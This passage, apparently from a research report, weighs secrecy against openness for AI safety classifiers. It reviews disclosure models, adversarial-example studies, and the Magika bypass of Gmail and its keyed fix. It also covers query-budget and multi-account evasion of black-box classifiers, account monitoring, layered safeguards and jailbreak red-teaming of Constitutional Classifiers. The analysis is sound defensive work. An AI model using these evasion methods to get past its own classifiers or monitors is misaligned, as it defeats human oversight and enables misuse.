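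In a 2004 paper, Swire reorganised the model around how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders (summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*). This gives four cases, which Swire named after the settings where they are typical.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
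| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

People who quote "no security through obscurity" usually have the open-source case in mind, and people who say "loose lips sink ships" are thinking of the military case. Different facts about the same classifier can belong in different cells. Its overall error rate probably belongs under open source, and its triggers for human review under military. A description of a new family of bypasses looks like information sharing, since it could help other developers protect their own models but could also help attackers.

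Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called Swire's model "semi-mathematical", because it ranks each factor as high or low without numbers. The model therefore gives no answer in the hardest case, when a disclosure greatly helps both attackers and defenders. An owner who cites attackers as the reason for secrecy may be at least partly concerned about competitors, a motive Swire took up separately in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*.

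### Who comes looking

Neither Anderson nor Swire asked whether secrecy changes who bothers to look for flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, made this the centre of a game-theoretic model, published in October 2026. They wanted to give the security consensus against secrecy a theoretical basis. (Sunoo Park is also one of the authors of the survey by Hall and colleagues.)

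The players are people searching for flaws. Good searchers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and bad ones exploit it or sell it. Each searcher chooses at most one system to examine. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs k. The first to find a flaw in a system collects a reward. Park and Park assume that a find is usually worth more to bad searchers, since ransomware and data theft can bring in millions, whereas good searchers get a modest bounty, some professional reputation and the satisfaction of helping. They give both groups the same range of skill to isolate the effect of the difference in rewards.

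If n people examine the same system, searcher i wins with probability

p_i = w(s_i) / Σ w(s_j)

where s_i is the searcher's skill, w is a function that turns skill into a weight, and the sum runs over everyone examining that system. More skill means a larger weight and so a larger share of the total. A searcher who is alone always wins, and n equally skilled searchers each win with probability 1/n. The expected payoff is the value of a find times the probability of winning, minus k if the system is closed.

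Suppose there are two systems, one open and one closed, and two equally skilled searchers, one good and one bad. A find is worth 3 to the good searcher and 10 to the bad one, and examining the closed system subtracts 4 from either searcher's return. The good searcher never chooses the closed system, because even a certain find there would return 3 − 4 = −1. The bad searcher can expect 10 / 2 = 5 from sharing the open system, or 10 − 4 = 6 from taking the closed system alone. The bad searcher therefore takes the closed system, and the good searcher has the open one to themselves. This is an equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching alone.

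If the cost rises to 6, the closed system is worth only 4 to the bad searcher, who stays with the open one for 5. Nobody examines the closed system, so secrecy has worked. But if a second bad searcher joins, three people share the open system and each bad searcher can expect only 3.33. One of them then does better by moving to the closed system for 4.

| Searchers | Cost of examining the closed system | Bad searcher's payoff with everyone at the open system | Payoff from moving to the closed system alone | Who finds the flaw in the closed system |
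|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 4 | 5 | 6 | The bad searcher |
| 1 good, 1 bad | 6 | 5 | 4 | Nobody |
| 1 good, 2 bad | 6 | 3.33 | 4 | A bad searcher |

The cost of entry keeps out everyone except those who value a find highly, and these tend to be the bad searchers. Park and Park call this selection. Congestion makes a system less attractive as more people examine it. It eventually pushes somebody into the closed system, and selection makes that person likely to be bad. One more good searcher at the open system would have crowded it as much as the second bad one did.

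Park and Park first prove a version of this for two searchers who vary in skill and don't know each other's type. If a find is worth at least twice the cost k to a bad searcher, a bad winner is more likely in the closed system than in the open one, provided each system has a winner. The example meets this condition at a cost of 4, because the find is worth 10 and twice the cost is 8, but fails it at a cost of 6, because twice the cost is then 12.

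They then allow a large and uncertain number of searchers, who differ in how much they value a find. Bad searchers tend to value it more, though some good ones may value it more than some bad ones. In every equilibrium, if someone finds a flaw in each system, the finder is more likely to be good in the open system than in the closed one. That alone doesn't make the open system safer, because nobody might examine the closed one, as happened at cost 6. With enough searchers this becomes unlikely. If an average of five people examine a system, the chance that nobody does is under 1%. The open system is then more likely to have a good finder. The closed one is more likely to have a bad finder, as long as the share of bad searchers who value a find very highly is clearly larger than the share of good searchers who do. The same holds for every pair of open and closed systems when there are many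 of each.

Closing a system can greatly increase the share of bad searchers among those who examine it. In one of the paper's numerical settings, a fifth of all searchers are bad, and a find is worth twice as much to them on average as to good ones. If only people who value a find at more than 4 examined the closed system, about 14% of the bad searchers and 2% of the good ones would do so, and around 65% of those examining it would be bad.

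How many searchers are enough depends heavily on the gap in rewards between good and bad searchers. When a find is worth twice as much on average to bad searchers as to good ones, Park and Park calculate that between 6 and 28 searchers suffice, depending on the cost of entry and the importance of skill. When the averages are almost equal, at 2 and 1.9, the number ranges from 15 to 4,303. These are cautious upper bounds, so the true numbers are probably lower.

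Park and Park acknowledge that their proofs require at least some good searchers, however few, to be able to examine open systems without effort or expense, as happens when someone discovers a flaw by accident. If every searcher has to spend even a little effort or money, the results don't automatically hold. As the number of potential searchers grows, crowding leaves only the most highly motivated people willing to examine any system, and the mix of good and bad searchers becomes similar in open and closed systems. Park and Park expect the open system to remain safer for realistic numbers of searchers, because a little effort or expense changes the mix only slightly, but they argue for this without proving it. The caveat matters for classifiers, since a serious test usually takes time and often money.

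### Does the result apply to classifiers?

The model covers only who finds a flaw first. Park and Park assume that a flaw reported by a good finder gets repaired, so a good finder who gets there first prevents one successful attack. But if a classifier's owner can block only the reported wording, the next attacker tries a variant, and finding the flaw first helps much less. When there are a million rare flaws, as in Anderson's example, it hardly matters who finds any particular one.

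Park and Park suggest treating repeated searches as a series of games, in which a system becomes a less valuable target each time someone finds a flaw. This works for a program with a few dozen serious bugs. It would also work for a classifier if each report let the owner block a whole family of bypasses, but not if the bypasses are practically endless.

They briefly discuss ordinary software, where AI tools are finding flaws faster than people can repair them and the backlog of unpatched flaws is growing. Good searchers might become less motivated if nobody fixes what they report, which the authors say would only strengthen the paper's result. That seems right as a claim about who finds flaws first. But who finds a flaw first matters because a good searcher's discovery can make the system safer, and a backlog makes that less likely.

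The assumption that bad searchers value a find more than good ones do is also uncertain. A criminal who needs a working bypass may value it far more than any researcher does. But many people who attack AI models are hobbyists who want to show that they can, and a generous bounty could easily be worth more to a researcher than a bypass is to them. If good searchers valued a find more, a high barrier to entry would mostly keep out bad searchers rather than good ones.

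A system is "open" in this model if it has a low examination cost, whether or not it is published. Park and Park count transparency, documentation, promises not to sue researchers and payments for reports as forms of openness, and an owner can provide some of these while keeping the weights private. In the example at cost 4, suppose the owner of the closed system gives the good searcher free access and adds a bounty that raises the value of a find there from 3 to 7. The good searcher now prefers the closed system even if the bad searcher is there too, since half of 7 is more than the 3 it would get from the open system. The bad searcher then chooses the open system, where it gets 10 without competition, over following the good searcher for 5 − 4 = 1, and the good searcher finds the flaw in the closed system.

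Park and Park don't analyse this case, but it follows from their payoff rule and suits classifiers better than a simple choice between open and closed. Their reasoning mainly supports making it easy and rewarding for well-meaning people to look. Publication is only one way to do that, and it also makes looking easier for everyone else.

The theorems compare systems that exist side by side, so a proof that open systems are safer than closed ones doesn't establish that there would be fewer attacks if every system were open. In the example, the bounty makes the closed system safer, but the bad searcher now finds the flaw in the open system, which previously had only a good searcher. If the closed system instead becomes free to examine, the two searchers will probably still split up, and each system then has a roughly even chance that the bad searcher finds its flaw. Opening the closed system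 therefore makes it safer, but makes the other system less safe by about as much.

### When honest users must guess the rule

Besides leaving flaws for malicious people to find, secrecy can harm honest users by making them guess how a classifier decides. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied this second harm in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. In strategic classification, people change their own data to get a better result. For example, a bank expects applicants to polish their applications, so it sets a stricter standard than it otherwise would. Honest applicants then have to polish theirs too to get the loans they deserve.

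In a simple example, people with a credit score of 600 or more are good risks, and anyone can easily add up to 50 points without becoming more reliable. A bank sets the bar at 650. If it announces this, everyone who starts at 600 or above can reach the bar and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If it keeps the bar secret and applicants guess 640, those between 600 and 640 raise their scores only to 640, and those between 640 and 650 think they are already safe. Because of a ten-point error in the guess, the bank rejects every good applicant between 600 and 650. If applicants guess 660 instead, the bank loses only those between 600 and 610, who think the bar is out of reach and don't try.

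Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the classifier's error rate when users respond to their guess at the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the true rule. They prove that this price is positive whenever the share of users whose result changes under secrecy is more than twice the error rate under the public rule. Everyone whose result changes goes from approval to rejection. Rejecting someone who should not have been approved corrects a mistake, but these corrections can't outnumber the mistakes made under the public rule. So if more than twice that number of results change, secrecy must add more mistakes than it corrects. When fewer results change, the price can be negative, meaning secrecy makes the classifier more accurate.

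In a test on artificial data, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each user had seen only a handful of past decisions. The increase levelled off at around 30 points once users had seen about 100, even though their guesses about the rule were almost perfect by then. A second test used 20,222 real records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other, and simulated how users would respond. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 points at first, and still by about 4 when each user had seen 4,096 decisions. When users had few decisions to learn from, the secret rule turned down roughly half of the creditworthy users who would have succeeded under a public one. Secrecy hurt users with few connections on the site most, because they had less to learn from.

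The owner's underlying problem is that secrecy leaves it unable to predict how users will guess. Ghalme and colleagues show that if the owner could predict these guesses, it could again train a suitable classifier.

A safety margin resembles the bank's raised bar, and a nurse who has to guess what clinical context to add is in the same position as an applicant guessing the bar. The models by Anderson and by Park and Park omit this disadvantage of secrecy.

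The comparison fails partly because Ghalme and colleagues assume that everyone gains equally from approval and will therefore go to equal trouble to get it. Someone who badly wants a weapon recipe may try 50 wordings, while the nurse gives up after two. A published rule might then help the attacker more than the nurse, and no threshold would separate them cleanly.

The other problem is that the model gives wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals equal weight, which is reasonable for small loans. But in the model, secrecy only turns approvals into rejections. For a safety classifier with a fixed rule, this means secrecy could raise the false positive rate but never the false negative rate, so it would harm only honest users. An owner who considers letting one weapon recipe through worse than wrongly refusing a thousand nurses could accept the whole proof and still keep the rule secret.

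## Experiments on what attackers gain from knowing the classifier

These models mostly assume that secrecy makes attacks harder, but they don't measure by how much. Researchers can measure this by attacking a classifier with and without a particular piece of information. Most such experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. A person looking at an altered photograph of a dog still sees a dog, but the classifier may label it a cat.

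### Hiding whether a model is defended

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tests how much an attacker gains from knowing whether a classifier is defended. A defended model is one that its developers have strengthened against adversarial examples, for instance by training it on them. The attacker cannot see or query the target model, so they prepare an altered image on a substitute model and submit it to the target once. The substitute can also be defended or undefended, so the attacker has to guess which kind the target is.

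The researchers ran nine published attacks on classifiers for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). Of the 181 classifiers, 18 served as substitutes and 163 as targets. The table gives the average share of images that the targets mislabelled.

| Images | Target | No attack | Undefended substitute | Defended substitute |
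|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers did better when their substitute model matched the target, even when the two models used different defences. The strength of the substitute's defence made little difference. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) had already found in *RobustBlack* that defended substitutes raised attack success against defended targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points.

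A wrong guess can therefore weaken an attack considerably. If attackers always assumed that the target was undefended, the best of the nine attacks would make a defended CIFAR-10 model mislabel about 17% of images, compared with 29% if they guessed correctly. But an attacker who expects owners to defend their models will guess correctly without being told.

To allow for this, Fenaux and colleagues compared two games. In the first, the owner and the attacker choose at the same time, and the researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by switching alone. The second is a Stackelberg game, in which the owner chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The difference in the attacker's success between the two games is the price of transparency. For one strong attack on ImageNet, the error rates were:

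| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner has to choose openly, they will defend the model. The attacker will then use a defended substitute, and the target will mislabel 36.41% of images. If the choice is hidden, the owner can do slightly better by using an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then about 36.07% whether the attacker's substitute is undefended (0.215 × 58.16 + 0.785 × 30.01) or defended (0.215 × 34.84 + 0.785 × 36.41). Secrecy therefore reduces the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

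Defending a model makes it less accurate on ordinary images, which is why the undefended model is useful here. Its error rate starts about four points lower than the defended model's. An attack prepared for the defended model adds 10.6 points to the undefended model's error rate and 8.1 to the defended one's, so the undefended model still has the lower error rate under that attack. The owner gains by sometimes using the undefended model, which avoids the side effects of the defence, while the attacker still prepares for the defended one.

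Secrecy helped the owner in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, the benefit was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points on ImageNet, or nine of the 5,000 images tested. Defending the model openly made far more difference, cutting the error rate under the most effective attack from 98% to 29% on CIFAR-10 and from 71% to 36% on ImageNet.

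Fenaux and colleagues conclude that, in their games, hiding whether a model is defended benefits its owner. Against a well-informed attacker the benefit is tiny, and it exists only if the owner really does leave the model undefended some of the time. Leaving a fifth of a safety classifier's traffic undefended would be hard to justify. Secrecy helps much more against attackers who guess badly, by up to about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet.

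The study also makes transparency look slightly worse than it has to be, because the transparent owner must commit to a single option. An owner could instead choose among the options at random, publish the odds, and hide only the outcome of each draw. In a game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, publishing the best odds does not leave the owner worse off, because they limit the attacker to the same average result even if the attacker knows them. The only secret left is the outcome of a random draw that the owner can repeat at will, which is much closer to Kerckhoffs's key than a hidden design is.

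An experiment like this can measure how much hiding one fact helps against one class of attack. It can't show how long the fact would stay hidden, because the attacker never probes the target or gets a second try. Nobody in the experiment repairs flaws or decides whether to look for them, which is what drives the result in Park and Park's model. The classifiers sort everyday pictures, so the percentages don't apply to a filter for typed requests or to perceptual hashes, which researchers have tested separately.

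### Choosing among classifiers at random

Several research groups have tried random choice as a defence in its own right. Suppose an owner has two classifiers that no altered input can fool at once, and tosses a coin to choose which one handles each input. Any attack then fails at least half the time, even if the attacker has full copies of both classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) included a proof that, in the worst case, some randomised classifier beats any fixed one. In its experiments, random choice improved accuracy under attack by about 15% over a single defended model.

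Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the standard test attack could miss inputs that would fool one of the classifiers. When they used an attack designed for random mixtures, the earlier improvement disappeared and the mixture did worse than the single defended model.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that random choice also does badly against attackers who keep trying. If a randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. In the coin-toss example, an attacker who submits the same input five times has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. If the owner instead tossed the coin once and kept the result, there would be a 50% chance of blocking all five attempts.

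Lucas and colleagues also compared three randomised defences with versions that reused the same random values for every input. Two were about as robust without fresh randomness. The third classified 88% of attacked images correctly in its original form and 67% with one fixed random pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%. Most of the protection had come from parts of the defences other than fresh randomness.

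*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) examines when choosing a classifier at random can still help against people who game classifiers, like the loan applicants in the model by Ghalme and colleagues. Random choice is likely to help if several classifiers are nearly as good as the best one but rely on different features, so that gaming one doesn't help much with another. It also helps if the people who could game one of two classifiers but not both are mostly people who should be rejected.

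Safety classifiers may well meet the second condition, but the first is doubtful because different models' errors overlap. Random choice would also treat honest users inconsistently. A nurse might have a question blocked in the morning and answered in the afternoon, and would learn that repeating a question can get it answered.

### Secret preprocessing

Another approach is to draw a secret value once and build the classifier around it. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) applied Kerckhoffs's second requirement, assuming that attackers know the algorithm and the training data but not a secret key. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) added that a defender could respond to an attack by changing the key, or sell versions with different keys to different customers. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*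 (2020), the key determined how the system transformed an image before the classifier saw it, so replacing the key meant retraining the classifier. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) reported that carefully designed attacks could bypass this earlier key-based defence, and proposed a new one.

Gmail used an AI classifier called Magika to identify the types of email attachments and send each to a suitable malware scanner. Google had also published the model with the same weights. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured, with Gmail's permission, what an attacker could do with the public copy. For seven common file types, they made Magika misidentify 90% of files by changing at most 13 bytes per file, without damaging the files. They also got a malicious PDF past Gmail's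 whole malware detection system and into an account they controlled.

They then tested what Google would gain by running a private version while the public one stayed available:

- **A retrained model.** Training the same design again from a different random start cut the attack's success from 90% to 35% when the attacker changed ten bytes. Attackers who trained more substitutes of their own recovered most of the loss.
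- **Hidden reading positions.** Magika reads only certain parts of each file. Changing these and keeping the new positions secret made attacks much harder for someone with a single substitute. With enough substitutes (the researchers trained up to about 4,000), success rose above 90% again.
- **A secret key.** The private classifier scrambled each input with one round of AES, a standard encryption method, before reading it. An attacker who had trained 512 substitutes with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time.

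Google put the keyed version into Gmail, where scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Anyone can still study the public model, but Nasr and colleagues found that access to it no longer helps attackers craft successful attacks.

The key probably works better than hidden reading positions because there are so many possible keys. An attacker can train substitutes for most plausible reading positions, or work out the positions from the classifier's responses. Similarly, *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2023) found that an unknown but ordinary preprocessing step made attacks up to seven times less effective, but that an attacker could identify the step with a few hundred queries, after which the attacks worked as well as before.

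Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still succeed by obtaining the weights and key, or by querying the live system many times. Changing a large number of bytes, even at random, also causes errors. They couldn't strengthen the encryption because extra rounds of AES made the classifier much less accurate. They suspect that one round is tolerable because file types have very different patterns, and they don't know whether the method would work on harder tasks. Scrambling the words of a request would probably remove too much information for a classifier that has to understand what the request means.

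In this case, publishing the weights clearly helped attackers. Nasr and colleagues argue that it also let researchers study a real system and develop a better defence. Magika's developers had also invited people to send adversarial examples. But these researchers worked at Google and had help from Gmail's staff, so the case is weak evidence about whether outsiders would have found and reported the problem.

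### Hidden scores and query limits

A black-box attacker doesn't need a substitute model if they can query the real classifier enough times. Owners can make each response less useful to the attacker by returning only the decision and hiding the score. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.95 to 0.85 knows that the last change helped. If the threshold is 0.8 and the owner hides the score, the attacker sees only that both attempts were blocked.

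Attackers need more queries when a classifier hides its scores, but the number of extra queries has fallen sharply. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, fooled a commercial Google image classifier despite limited queries and incomplete scores. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the first attack using only a classifier's decisions needed over 100,000 queries, and that later attacks reduced this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In 2026, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defeated leading deployed classifiers while seeing only whether each query was flagged.

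An owner therefore shouldn't count on hidden scores to protect a classifier that people can query freely. Limiting queries is more promising, especially if the owner counts the blocked ones separately. Debenedetti and colleagues write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, c₀ is the small cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag, which might get the account suspended. They tested existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, counting a query as flagged if it received the label that the attacker wanted to avoid. At least half of the queries were flagged in every case. The most economical attack typically needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

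If a service closed an account after ten flags, that attack would use up 25 accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned it to trigger 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flags, which would reduce the number to between 10 and 12. The redesigned attack made more unflagged queries, so limits on total use still matter. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) illustrates this with the social network X, which allows 2,400 posts a day per account. An attack designed only to avoid flags might make a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. The flags would use up about 10 accounts, but an attacker who opened a new account at each daily limit would need about 400 for the rest. Salmani and colleagues designed attacks that balance these two demands on accounts, and reduced the total by up to 40% in some settings.

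### Monitoring accounts and query patterns

AISI recommends that defenders look for suspicious patterns across their traffic instead of judging each interaction separately. A classifier's owner could look for many similar requests that score close to the threshold, even if they come from different accounts. An innocent user might have one request blocked, but is unlikely to send 200 variations of it.

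Research on this kind of monitoring has had mixed results. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the search for an adversarial example, on the ground that remembering earlier queries gives the defender a new advantage. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later challenged the security of such defences. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed a basic difficulty: flagging queries that are too similar to earlier ones will also flag some harmless users. For example, a photographer may upload 40 nearly identical pictures from one wedding, or a nurse may reword a blocked question several times. It therefore seems safer to have a person review such patterns than to ban users automatically.

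Secrecy is more useful for silent alerts than for the classifier's scores, because a silent alert works like the hidden camera in Swire's model. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) proposed a related use of secrecy, in which the owner keeps some information about legitimate users out of the classifier. They argued that if the classifier checks everything the owner knows about these users, an attacker who evades it learns to imitate them perfectly. Holding some information back makes the classifier easier to evade, but the owner can detect attacks more easily and then retrain the classifier.

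An outside researcher looking for bypasses produces much the same pattern of queries as an attacker. An owner who monitors for such patterns therefore needs a way to recognise approved testers, or they may ban the people most likely to report a flaw.

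## Experiments on combining several safeguards

Most of these experiments tested one defence at a time, but the owner of an AI model usually runs several. A second safeguard helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. A few recent experiments give some idea of how often that happens.

### A request's path through six layers

Suppose a stranger opens an account with an AI company and asks its model how to make a poison. A fully layered system could respond at six points:

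1. Access controls decide what the account may use before anyone types a request. They rely on facts about the person, such as a verified employer, that the wording of a request doesn't reveal.
2. Training shapes the model itself, so that it declines dangerous requests or lacks the knowledge to answer them. The model has the whole conversation to work from and usually understands it better than a small classifier would. But its developers also trained it to be helpful, and a jailbreak can exploit that.
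3. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. It can stop the exchange before the model has written anything, but it can't check what the answer would contain.
4. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway. It works from what the user would actually receive. Without the question, though, a harmful answer may look innocent.
5. Later review covers stored conversations, perhaps hours or days afterwards. Reviewers can compare hundreds of conversations and notice a pattern that no single one shows. By then the user already has the answers.
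6. Account action uses the person's whole record to prevent the next request. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) lists warning users, and throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating their access.

Safety training is often a weak layer by itself. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that leading models often answered questions that they correctly labelled as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 did this up to 30% of the time and Mistral Large over 50%, though both models are now old. A separate check can therefore add protection even if the same model carries it out.

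Developers can also combine safeguards during training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) examined models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The researchers added circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts on a harmful answer. The combination withstood some kinds of attack better than filtering alone did, and scored comparably on other tests. It may also have made the safeguards slightly harder to remove by retraining the model.

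Later review requires stored conversations, and some business customers don't let the AI company store them. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, covers a tool for such customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. Reviewers' findings can also improve the other layers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas ranging from fraud to biological misuse. In each case, Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

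### The arithmetic of shared errors

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It gives the basic calculation. If layer i misses an attack with probability m_i, and the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability

P = m_1 × m_2 × … × m_n

If three layers fail independently and each misses 10% of attacks, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which a single safeguard fails one time in a hundred, while several independent ones all fail at once one time in ten billion.

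Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a blind spot that all three layers share. Those attacks always succeed, so the total can't fall below 5% however many layers the owner adds. The table assumes that each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, and that the layers fail independently outside the blind spot.

| Attacks in the shared blind spot | Missed by two layers | Missed by three layers | Missed by four layers |
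|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

If all layers share a 5% blind spot, a third layer reduces the share of attacks that get through by only a quarter of a percentage point, and a fourth has almost no effect. Shrinking the blind spot to 1% would help far more than adding either layer. The blind spot also matters more over time, because once attackers learn what works, most serious attacks may fall within that original 5%.

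When any layer can block a request, false positives add up across layers. If three layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, the system blocks 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%, of harmless requests. The figure would be 3% if no two layers flagged the same harmless request, and 1% if all three always flagged the same ones. An owner would therefore like the layers to share false alarms but miss different harmful requests, although similar classifiers tend to share both kinds of error.

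An owner could instead block a request only when all three layers agree. That would cut the false positive rate to 0.0001%, but the system would miss about 27% of attacks, because an attack would get through if any one layer failed to flag it. Most real systems fall between these extremes. Fable 5's large safety margin involves a similar trade-off, with more false positives but fewer missed attacks.

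AI systems seem to share many errors, at least when they write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses two studies in which AI models wrote many versions of the same programs. The first covered 224 problems and twelve models. Versions from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and combining five versions by majority vote gave less than half of the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. The second study repeated a classic 1980s experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, and also found many shared failures. In both studies, using different models still helped. However, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

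### Fifteen defences against nineteen attacks

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested combinations of safeguards. They gathered 19 published attacks and 15 defences of three kinds. Input guards block harmful requests, output guards block harmful exchanges, and input modification rewrites a request before the model receives it. In their tests, the attacker sends single messages rather than holding a conversation, and can see only the replies.

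Luo and Han divided the attacks into groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of tries at each harmful goal. These query budgets ranged from 5 to 80, and an attack succeeded on a goal if any try worked. Vicuna, an early open model, answered plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, for 58 of 100 goals with a budget of 5 tries and for 98 with a budget of 80. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

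Luo and Han tested the defences against five representative attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. These models are old, but attacks on them succeed often enough to measure a reduction. To measure usefulness, they had an AI judge compare a model's answers to ordinary instructions with a reference model's, and recorded how much the defences lowered its win rate. The table gives the best single guard and the three combinations they recommend for different needs.

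| Defences | Reduction in attack success | Usefulness lost | Size of the defence models (billion parameters) | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single input guard | 79.9% | 9.6% | 7 | Not given |
| Two small input guards | 86.7% | 9.6% | 7.1 | None |
| Two input and two output guards | 94.6% | 7.8% | 35.1 | 0.48 s |
| Two input guards, rewriting and three output guards | 97.4% | 9.2% | 43.1 | 2.16 s |

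No single defence was best at everything, and the good combinations clearly outperformed their individual components. But the guards' errors were far from independent. Used alone, the four output guards left about 33%, 29%, 84% and 33% of attack success in place. If their errors had been independent, running all four together would have left about 2.7%, but Luo and Han measured 12.4%. The same calculation for the four input guards gives 2.2%, against a measured 4.6%. These estimates are rough because they multiply averages over several attacks and two models. The output guards were all language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The input guards were more varied, including a check for unusual wording and a tiny specialised detector, which might explain why they came closer to independence.

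Using all four input guards left 4.6% of attack success and reduced usefulness by 11.5%. Using two input and two output guards left 5.4% and reduced usefulness by 7.8%. In this comparison, the main benefit of splitting the guards between input and output was a smaller loss of usefulness.

Rewriting requests helped least. No single rewriting method cut attack success by more than 18.1%, and the same two methods together cut it by 21.9% in one order and 30.5% in the other. Adding a third method to the weaker order raised the reduction to 27.6% but lowered usefulness by 17.6%. Defences can interfere with each other, and multiplying their miss rates doesn't account for this.

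Luo and Han then tried their three recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a different set of harmful goals. The reductions stayed high, at 84.8% to 100%. They also sent 250 harmless prompts that sound risky, and neither model refused any of them without defences. The two larger combinations blocked 7–8% of these prompts and the small one blocked 1.2%. But the small combination lost the most usefulness on the other measure, up to 10.1%, so an owner who checked only one measure could easily choose the wrong combination.

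The main limitation is that Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models and didn't design any against a particular combination of safeguards, as a determined attacker would. They also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because attacks on them almost never succeeded in pilot runs.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has tested its own layered systems against people trying to break them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a constitution of plain-language rules and had an AI model write harmful and harmless examples for each rule. They translated and paraphrased these examples to vary them, then trained two classifiers on the results. The input classifier reads the request, and the output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and can halt the answer at any point.

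The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but the cause was a deployment error that let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. No calculation from the classifier's miss rate would have included this failure, because the classifier itself had worked.

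The prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues therefore built a second version, which refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, the system that withstood 3,000 hours of human attack was the prototype, not this version with a tolerable refusal rate.

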